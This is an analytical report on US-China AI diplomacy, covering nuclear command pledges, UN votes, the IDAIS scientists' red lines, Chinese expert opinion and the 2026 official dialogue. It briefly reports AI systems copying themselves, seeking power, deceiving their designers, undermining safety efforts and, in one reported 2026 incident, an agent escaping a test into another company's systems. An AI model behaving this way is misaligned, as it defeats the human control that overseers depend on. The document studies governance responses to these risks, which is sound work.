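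Each government reported the agreement in its own summary of the meeting; Xi and Biden did not sign a joint document. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The American readout also says that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China had used almost the same words in its 2021 paper, so Chinese diplomats got one of their government's preferred phrases into the American text.

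The difference in scope probably helps explain why China accepted the Lima wording after declining to sign in Seoul. The Seoul blueprint used the broad formula of 2022, which covers the people and machines that inform a nuclear decision or carry it out. Xi's promise in Lima covered only the decision itself. Status may also have mattered, because South Korea, an American ally, hosted the Seoul summit, whereas in Lima Xi dealt with the American president as an equal. Neither government has published enough about the negotiations to show which reason mattered more.

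### What the promise cost

The commitment did not require the United States to give up anything it was planning to use. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that Biden had already prohibited using AI to bypass existing nuclear launch procedures a month before the Lima meeting.

China gave up slightly more than the United States, at least in theory. A country with a small arsenal has to worry that a surprise attack will kill its leaders before they can order retaliation, so it could build a system that launches automatically if it loses contact with them. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s, although outside accounts suggest that a few officers in a bunker still had to send the final order. Xi and Biden did not say which people must decide or how much they must know, so even a system like Perimeter might comply.

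Chinese leaders are unlikely to want a fully automatic launch system anyway. China's State Council Information Office describes nuclear command as "highly centralized" and says units must follow the Central Military Commission's orders exactly. The Party guards its control over the army closely, so it has little reason to hand its most important military decision to software. China's no-first-use pledge also reduces the need for speed, because a force that retaliates only after an attack doesn't have to decide within minutes. That could change if China prepares to launch its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads hit them, because its leaders would have much less time to decide and automation would become more tempting.

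Inspection would have been close to impossible, and both governments would have refused it. Inspectors would have had to examine the software in some of the most secret computers in either country, and the owner could have changed it after they left. They would also have had to judge whether the officer at the console was making a decision or just approving the computer's recommendation.

The commitment suited China because it disclosed China's intentions but not its capabilities, applied equally to both countries and restricted no Chinese technology. It also runs against two of the conditions for cooperation drawn from Chinese texts. China prefers rules that bind all states, yet it made this commitment with the United States alone after rejecting a text from a gathering of many more countries. It also made the commitment four months after suspending nuclear arms control talks over American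 weapons for Taiwan. The White House put the promise in the paragraph on AI, so China could make it without appearing to resume those talks. Since the promise required so little of China, neither exception proves that China would do the same when more was at stake.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, holds a similar view. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire's paper, argues that the nuclear promise was sensible but is "likely a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other part of its forces. McGuire favours pressing China with tighter export controls and so has a reason to play down what talks can achieve, but the argument about incentives is strong. The promise still has some use, because an official in either country who opposed an automatic launch system could cite the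 leader's own words.

### Votes, signatures and a narrow ban

China's record elsewhere shows a similar preference for general principles over specific duties in nuclear command.

| Text | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action, 2023 | Responsible military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Military AI, including actions that inform or carry out nuclear decisions | Declined | Endorsed |
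| Xi-Biden statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | All nuclear command systems, including those with AI | Abstained | Opposed |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Informal exchanges among states in Geneva | Did not oppose or abstain | Opposed |
| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | Responsible military AI | Declined | Declined |

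The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), proposed by Mexico, demanded human control and oversight over all of nuclear command and urged the nuclear powers to publish national policies saying so. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. Britain, France and the United States objected that it ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter first. According to RSIS, China abstained for similar reasons.

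The objection about benefits has some merit. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, made much the same criticism, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt's delegate complained at the same meeting that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear powers, which still did not support it.

China looks more cooperative than the United States on military AI in general. According to the United Nations, the Assembly passed its other resolution by 167 votes to 5, with the United States voting against. China neither opposed it nor abstained, so it almost certainly voted in favour. The American delegation feared a system of "centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. But informal exchanges demand very little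 of China, and neither country joined the declaration at the next summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain. There a Chinese official, Li Chijiang, explained his government's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

China supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but one so narrow that it would prohibit almost nothing. In 2018 it told a UN group of experts that these weapons have five features: they are lethal, work without human control for the whole of their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and teach themselves new abilities that their makers did not expect. In 2022 it proposed banning weapons of this kind as "unacceptable" and regulating the rest.

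Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that China supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing them. On the day China announced this position, its air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. The ban would not cover a drone that chose and attacked its own targets if its operator could call it back. Few commanders would want the weapons it would cover, which they could neither aim nor stop. A narrow ban could still be a first step towards a wider one. The United States has long opposed any new treaty on these weapons, so China can appear more willing to agree to one without giving up much.

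### What Chinese military writers expect from AI

The PLA expects AI to transform warfare. It calls this change *zhinenghua* (智能化), usually translated as "intelligentisation", which means building AI into weapons, planning and command. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes Chinese officers who expected combat to become too fast for the human mind. One of them, Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College, thought people would have to leave most battlefield decisions to machines.

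The PLA is also drawn to AI because of its own weaknesses. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and official military media complain that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions in combat. Software that recommends a plan could make up for some of this inexperience, but an inexperienced commander would also find it harder to notice when the recommendation is wrong.

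Other Chinese military writers doubt that the technology is ready. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers worried about shortages of useful military data, weak sensors and networks, and systems that an enemy could hack or deceive. Some feared that untrustworthy AI could escalate a conflict. These worries are probably sincere because the articles were written in Chinese for colleagues, although some writers may also have hoped to attract research money. Most of the faults they describe are reasons to improve AI rather than use less of it. Chinese officers might therefore be more willing to discuss tests and safeguards than limits on military AI.

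China's defence ministry publicly uses the principle of human control to criticise the United States. In March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" (China Daily, 2026) and said the world of the film *The Terminator* could one day become real (TRT World, *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*). The reports gave China a fair reason to raise the issue, but Jiang's argument would apply equally to a Chinese army that followed Chen's advice.

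### Sun Chenghao's proposals

In May 2026, as Trump and Xi prepared to meet in Beijing, Chinese analysts thought the two leaders might discuss the 2024 understanding in more detail, according to the South China Morning Post's *Could military AI use be agenda when Chinese and US leaders meet*. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposed building on that understanding by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and then taking it to the UN. Britain and France had already made a broader promise in 2022, so the main gain would be Russia's commitment.

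Sun also wants to extend the principle to other strategic systems that deter an enemy. He does not name any, and leaves scholars and retired officers to start defining them in Track II dialogues. Defining them would be difficult. Missile defences and anti-satellite weapons might qualify, but interceptors often have to react faster than people can, so requiring a human decision for each shot could make them useless.

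Sun's most useful proposal is to break a nuclear weapons system into the steps that lead to a decision, identify what AI could do wrong at each, and agree on limits that both governments can accept. This would cover warning, analysis and communication, which the Lima statement left out. Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command "unrealistic" and says that both countries should also consider AI's benefits. The American, British and French delegations made a similar point about benefits at the UN, so the American and Chinese governments may be closer on this than their votes suggest.

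The obstacle is secrecy, because officials could hardly discuss real warning systems without revealing how their country would detect an attack and respond. They could start by discussing an imaginary country, as officers do in war games, and agree, for example, that no government should act on an AI warning unless a separate sensor has confirmed it. Sun is cautious even about this kind of official contact. On military matters, he advises the two governments to promote principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". The CNAS article, by contrast, recommends moving quickly to official talks among experts on what human control requires, and widening them to cover conventional weapons.

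### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced what sounded like a much larger commitment. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

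Bessent described the agreement in several ways in the same interview, and they differ in meaning. One would require people to take part in *any* military decision, so an air defence system could not fire at a missile by itself. He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which would allow it to act alone in minor ones. His last and narrowest version was that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". Almost every army already meets that standard, because commanders order major operations. Machines could still choose the targets once the operation had begun.

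The Chinese account mentions no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published the day before the interview, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He does not refer to military decisions. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, although the same summary reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

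Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. China's public position is that people must control all relevant weapons systems, so Xi could have agreed to any of the three versions without changing Chinese policy. Chinese officials may have left the point out because the leaders had not settled the wording. But Bessent was defending the results of the trip on television, and although the White House and the Chinese government published a matching sentence in 2024, they have not done so this time. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding in writing.

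## Unofficial AI dialogues: what Chinese scientists and scholars endorse

Xi's understandings with Biden and Trump leave open what human control of AI requires in practice. Chinese scientists and scholars have been more specific in Track II talks with Western colleagues. Since 2023 some of them have endorsed a ban on AI that copies itself without permission, delays to the release of dangerous models, and even international audits. Their signatures don't commit Beijing to anything, and the signatories are not a random sample of Chinese experts.

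### The two main channels

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have discussed AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, heads CISS. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, says that unofficial (Track II) talks between the two countries have continued quietly as relations worsened. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao 2026) lists the topics, which include loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks, confidence-building measures and the meaning of basic terms.

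The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more public and more scientific. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both Turing Award winners, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, co-founded the dialogues with them. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own account. Participants usually talk for two or three days, sign a joint statement and present it to officials.

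### The Beijing red lines

At their second meeting, in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five things that no AI system should do. They published the list in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Red line | What no AI system should do | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance | How closely must a person supervise? |
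| Power seeking | Act to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Which increases are undue? |
| Weapons | Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | How much help is substantial, and compared with what? |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | How large a loss? |
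| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four lines | How often is "consistently"? |

Most of these lines concern what a system can do, which developers can test before releasing it, but the line on power seeking concerns what a system does, so a regulator might learn of a violation only afterwards. The vague wording already causes difficulty. Xiao cites an incident in 2026 in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The wording alone does not settle whether that crossed the line on cyberattacks, because the scientists did not specify how large a loss counts as serious.

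They were bolder about enforcement. They wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, which they didn't specify. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and would spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. An international audit would decide whether each country's regulations met a common standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. Beijing has resisted much milder outside scrutiny in nuclear matters, and it objects to technology barriers it considers discriminatory.

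Fu Ying still signed, as did Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xue Lan, the State Council adviser. So did the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading model developer now called Z.ai. According to IDAIS's lists, the Western signatories included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, but nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the next two statements. The organisers report that the Chinese officials who met the group the next day "expressed enthusiasm". That is a polite response to foreign guests, and no Chinese regulator has since proposed the audit.

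### From loss of control to misuse

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and asked governments to keep it separate from competition over AI capabilities. The phrase was already in use in China. Two months earlier, several Chinese institutions had published a paper on the same idea, with Xue as lead drafter, so the Chinese participants were probably not just adopting Western language.

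Under the Venice scheme, regulators would set early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model might soon cross a red line. Models below them would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe, and independent experts might have to approve it before training could continue. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also proposes research on ways for one state to check another's claims, including devices built into AI chips. It leaves open the thresholds, the membership of the international coordinating body, and each government's share of the cost. Chip-based checks would be especially hard for Beijing to accept. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, over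 suspected tracking and shutdown features in chips made for China.

That same month the group met in Shanghai to discuss AI deception. Its members, who had previously described loss of control mainly as a future danger, now wrote that some systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts. They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify. Two of the signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry that tests AI models and helps write standards. Their signatures linked the dialogue more closely to the Chinese government than professors' signatures could.

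The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, turned to criminals and terrorists. The participants expected people with very few resources to acquire some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, with biological misuse to follow. Their full text appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They also wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber ability that would trigger testing and delayed release, but again they gave no numbers. These levels would be written into a "legal compact".

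The London text is easier for governments to accept than the Beijing one for two reasons. Each leading country would develop its own capacity to test models, and the scientists dropped their request for an international audit. A footnote also limits the threat to people acting without a government's authority, which excludes Chinese and American military hackers. Nuclear security projects lasted longest when they concerned thieves and smugglers, and the scientists may have found a similar opportunity for cooperation here.

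The scientists consider the proposed delays especially important for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Chinese developers specialise in such models, and according to Xiao, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley by coming so close to the leading American models. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who both signed, therefore endorsed a restraint that would fall heavily on their own country's industry.

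### Why individual experts support cooperation

According to Singer and colleagues, Yao said at a 2024 conference in Shanghai that people could now make machines that were "a new species" far stronger than themselves, and that this species would eliminate them if they did nothing. He thought that either the machines themselves or malicious users could cause this destruction.

Zeng Yi worries more about AI's motives. He has compared how a superintelligent AI would see people to how people see ants, and asks why it should be kind to humans if humans are not kind to other living things. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that nobody had given such a system "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue for red lines that would constrain the people and organisations behind AI as well as the systems. Zeng also signed the 2023 open letter calling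 for a pause in training the largest models.

Xue Lan bases his case for cooperation on self-interest. He told Euronews (2025) that rival governments don't want nuclear accidents in each other's countries because such accidents would not serve their interests. This is close to the American reasoning about locks on Soviet warheads. The argument applies well to an AI system that escapes human control, but less well to sharing a safety technique that would also help a rival build better products.

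Fu Ying has long combined concern about AI with criticism of Washington. In 2019 she led the drafting of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. When China's AI safety association launched in 2025, she wrote an article whose headline called for cooperation to rise above "geopolitical interference". In February 2026 she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

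Xiao Qian prefers small technical steps because she considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She would begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists, where the two governments' interests overlap most. They could draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and name the infrastructure they want to protect. She suggests that a technical group on faulty AI systems meet regularly to compare testing methods. She considers children's safety and the effects of AI on jobs the least sensitive subjects. She fears most that one government will mistake the other's malfunctioning software for an attack. She also asks for some political restraint, such as no new sanctions just before a meeting, and for places where researchers can speak without risking their ability to travel later.

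Her colleague Dong Ting goes further on verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere work out how to do independent checks without exposing trade secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Success would remove one of the main Chinese objections to inspection, but the techniques would have to satisfy security officials as well as engineers.

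### Conditions and doubts

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts cooperation on three conditions, according to AI Safety in China. The first is reciprocity. Both countries should share methods of testing models and reporting incidents, and China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States wrote alone. The second is a limited scope. Cooperation should cover only serious dangers, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command, so that Washington cannot use safety as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. The third is openness. Poorer countries must have a say, and a few technological powers must not form a closed club.

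These conditions resemble the Chinese government's terms for arms control, except that Cai, in the newsletter's summary, doesn't ask the United States to move first or accept heavier duties. Equal terms may look fair to her because Chinese companies are much closer to their American rivals in AI than China's nuclear force is to America's.

A May 2026 essay from CICIR is less consistent with her third condition. It argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and influence to lead the world towards effective AI governance. It warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast the technology is moving. Because CICIR has long had ties to the Ministry of State Security, the essay is better evidence than a professor's article that the security bureaucracy tolerates this argument, but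 it doesn't commit the ministry to any particular measure.

Cai's first two conditions show that even some people who favour talks are suspicious of American motives. The suspicion has some basis, because Washington discusses shared risks while restricting China's access to chips. It is less justified in the case of IDAIS, because two of its four founders are Chinese, Chinese institutions have hosted two of its five meetings, and the measures it proposes would bind American companies too.

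Other scientists take AI risks seriously but disagree about which ones matter. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has warned for years that neural networks are unreliable and hard to control. But Logogram reports that in 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons and worried more about fraud using faked videos. He also sees a built-in conflict between intelligence and control, since a machine that always obeys cannot show much initiative. If he is right, some of the red lines may be impossible to enforce without giving up useful abilities.

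Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed both the pause letter and the Beijing red lines. In 2025 he argued for faster work on defences without slowing AI itself, comparing this to answering a sharp spear with a stronger shield rather than a blunter spear. Signing a list of red lines is therefore weak evidence that someone would support slower development.

### Two studies of common ground

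In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared public statements from the two countries. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "general artificial intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritized officials, senior academics and people likely to advise governments. They found that experts in both countries worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Only the Chinese material dealt with censorship.

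Their study shows that such concern exists in China but cannot show how common it is. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they would have passed over an expert who thought the danger exaggerated. They say their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive. They print only 12 Chinese quotations, and seven of those come from two documents, a technical standard and a government initiative. The seven American quotations include one from Bengio, who works in Canada.

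The second study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), used a broader and more careful method. In April 2024, the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards, company white papers and technical reports. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by risk and by method of governance. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

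| Agreement | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users' lack of information; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Bias; fragile or unexplained systems; weak cybersecurity; dangerous capabilities | Testing; outside audits; registration; labels on AI content |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure; risk assessments; liability; limits on data and computing power |

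The two countries agreed most about ordinary product quality. On dangerous capabilities, American documents covered AI that copies itself or evades control much more than Chinese ones did. A Chinese committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft safety standard but removed the reference from a later draft. CAICT tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals, but it grouped the subject with gambling and pornography as illegal content. An American evaluator would more often ask whether the model made a weapon easier to build. The two countries agreed only weakly on disclosure, as one would expect from China's record on nuclear weapons.

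These results are now dated. The American sample relied heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has rescinded. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they sorted the passages. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS and has an interest in finding subjects to discuss. But the team reported weak agreement as well as strong, and set out its criteria, so readers can check whether the conclusions follow.

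### Who gets invited, translated and quoted

The same people appear repeatedly in these dialogues. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all four IDAIS statements from 2023 to 2025, and Xue, Fu and Zeng each signed three. Many of the other Chinese signatories came from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the rest mainly from other universities, AI companies and CAICT. The lists for those years include nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or the PLA. Organisers have good reasons to invite people who speak English, know the subject and are free to travel, but those people are more likely than other Chinese experts to know and agree with Western ideas about AI risk. Anyone who attends and disagrees can also decline to sign.

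Advocates then choose the most striking quotations. In July, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo is open about being a collection of favourable statements, and its footnotes cite the originals. Zeng appears in four of its 12 entries. MIRI quotes Xi's call to "forestall loss of control" but leaves out his attack, in the same speech, on countries that stretch the idea of national security. It quotes Yao on machines that will deceive people. Yao also warned in July 2025 that a few countries or companies might keep AI to themselves, according to Zhang (2025). Someone who read only the memo could conclude that Chinese experts want above all to restrain AI, when many also want China and poorer countries to have more of it.

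An equally misleading memo could make the opposite case by quoting Zhang Bo's 2022 remarks on weapons and Huang's on spears, while omitting Zhang's warnings about control and Huang's support for the pause. A fairer method is to choose the people first and then report everything they have said on the subject, including any changes of mind. Logogram does roughly this for three scientists, though its author selected them because they were outspoken about safety.

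### How far expert views reach policy

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) offers the best test of the experts' influence. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. In June 2024 several Chinese scientists at a conference in Beijing welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, and in July Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for one, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. That month the Party's Central Committee set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some set up websites presenting themselves as China's institute. The association appeared in February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris.

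The experts got an organisation, CnAISDA, but it mainly represents China abroad and leaves testing to its members, such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. In Britain, government officials test advanced models for dangerous abilities themselves. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* called CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat, and suggested that the government had not decided what it wanted. A network also meant that Beijing did not have to choose among rival institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that other countries had left China out when they founded their network of safety institutes, so international standing was an obvious motive.

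In July 2025 the association held a safety session at China's main AI conference. An official of the state planning commission said there that the association's members had founded it "with the support of the government", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Concordia AI is a Beijing AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so it is a participant as well as an observer.

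The same session produced a new version of Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments, with 22 signatories, up from 17. The companies promised to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk settings and to join international discussions. However, the new text no longer named AI agents and robots as subjects for safety research, and it didn't define the "frontier" risks that companies should prevent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek did not join this second round and that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Western companies' compliance was also uneven.

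Experts have had more visible success in shaping the leadership's language. In 2021 a government advisory committee led by Xue called for AI to remain always under human control, and Xi used nearly the same words in Shanghai five years later. The phrase is too common to prove that he took it from the committee. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning had a more direct route to the leadership, briefing the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he warned in public that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human prediction and control. It is not publicly known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

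The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has turned some of the scientists' ideas into practical tests. In 2025, with Concordia AI, it published a framework that sets red lines and earlier warning levels for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-copying. Its researchers then checked 18 advanced models against these thresholds. This work adds some of the detail missing from the Beijing statement, but neither Chinese nor American developers are required to follow the framework.

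## Official AI talks from 2024 to 2026 and the incident channel

Only governments can bind companies to the red lines that scientists draft, or officially warn each other when an AI system goes wrong. The American and Chinese governments have announced two sessions of official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The most concrete result is an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though the two governments have published almost nothing about how it will work.

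### Geneva, and two years without talks

Xi and Biden agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and planned no joint project. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI. The Americans didn't endorse that and preferred to talk about building "global consensus" rather than about rules or standards.

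Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American side in the talks. China sent the Foreign Ministry department that handles North America, supported by other ministries. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation had too many generalists and did not engage seriously with the risks of the most advanced models. A few months later, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China.

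Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on staffing, because neither delegation came from an institution with both technical skill and authority over advanced models. That helps explain why the meeting achieved so little. The simpler explanation for the two-year gap is that Trump's administration showed little interest in resuming the talks and concentrated on chip controls. Some Chinese scholars wanted to resume them, including Zhao Hai of CASS, who called for it at Davos in January 2026, as AI Safety in China reported.

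American interest revived in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. Geopolitechs suggests two reasons Washington might then have wanted to talk. Reviewing American models before release would slow American companies unless Chinese companies faced similar reviews, and controls on dangerous models would fail if criminals could get equivalent ones from China.

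Both reasons are selfish, which makes the American interest more believable. They also fit a common Chinese suspicion that Washington proposes guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. At the time, American government evaluators reportedly put DeepSeek's latest model about eight months behind the best American ones.

### The agreement in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them "when we are competing with each other".

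The two governments described the purpose differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a wider agenda before the summit, saying the two countries should race to the top on safety and "check brakes before setting off".

Bessent expected talks to begin within eight weeks, but they took about four months. Meanwhile, he raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies amid accusations that they had copied abilities from American models, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally, according to Xiao. The talks still went ahead, which is modest evidence that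 the two governments can cooperate on AI while quarrelling about it. But both also wanted a trade deal, and there was no crisis over Taiwan at the time.

### A first session inside the trade talks

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and discussed trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

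Bessent and He are more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, and Trump and Xi rely on them to manage the economic relationship. But neither runs his country's military, intelligence services or AI testing. Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate the many American agencies that want a say. It argues that China's commerce and foreign ministries can negotiate but cannot make the military, security and planning bodies comply.

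Linking AI to trade gives a government that wants lower tariffs a reason to keep attending the AI talks, but a collapse of the trade talks could end the AI talks too. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department speaks for China on AI at the UN, yet China gave the lead in its talks with Washington to the ministry's North America department in 2024 and to China's trade negotiator in 2026. This suggests that Beijing treats the talks more as a way to steady relations with Washington than as arms control.

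### Two versions of the Washington agreement

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

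| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

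The two passages match almost word for word, so officials had clearly negotiated them. They differ mainly in what they call AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China used "AI" in its own account and still does.

Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But most researchers use the term for hypothetical machines far more capable than people. An official who read "SI incident" in that sense could decide that a failure of an ordinary AI system did not count.

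The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The Chinese government listed the memorandum separately from the AI channel. It isn't clear whether officials should use the AI channel or the military one if a military AI system malfunctions.

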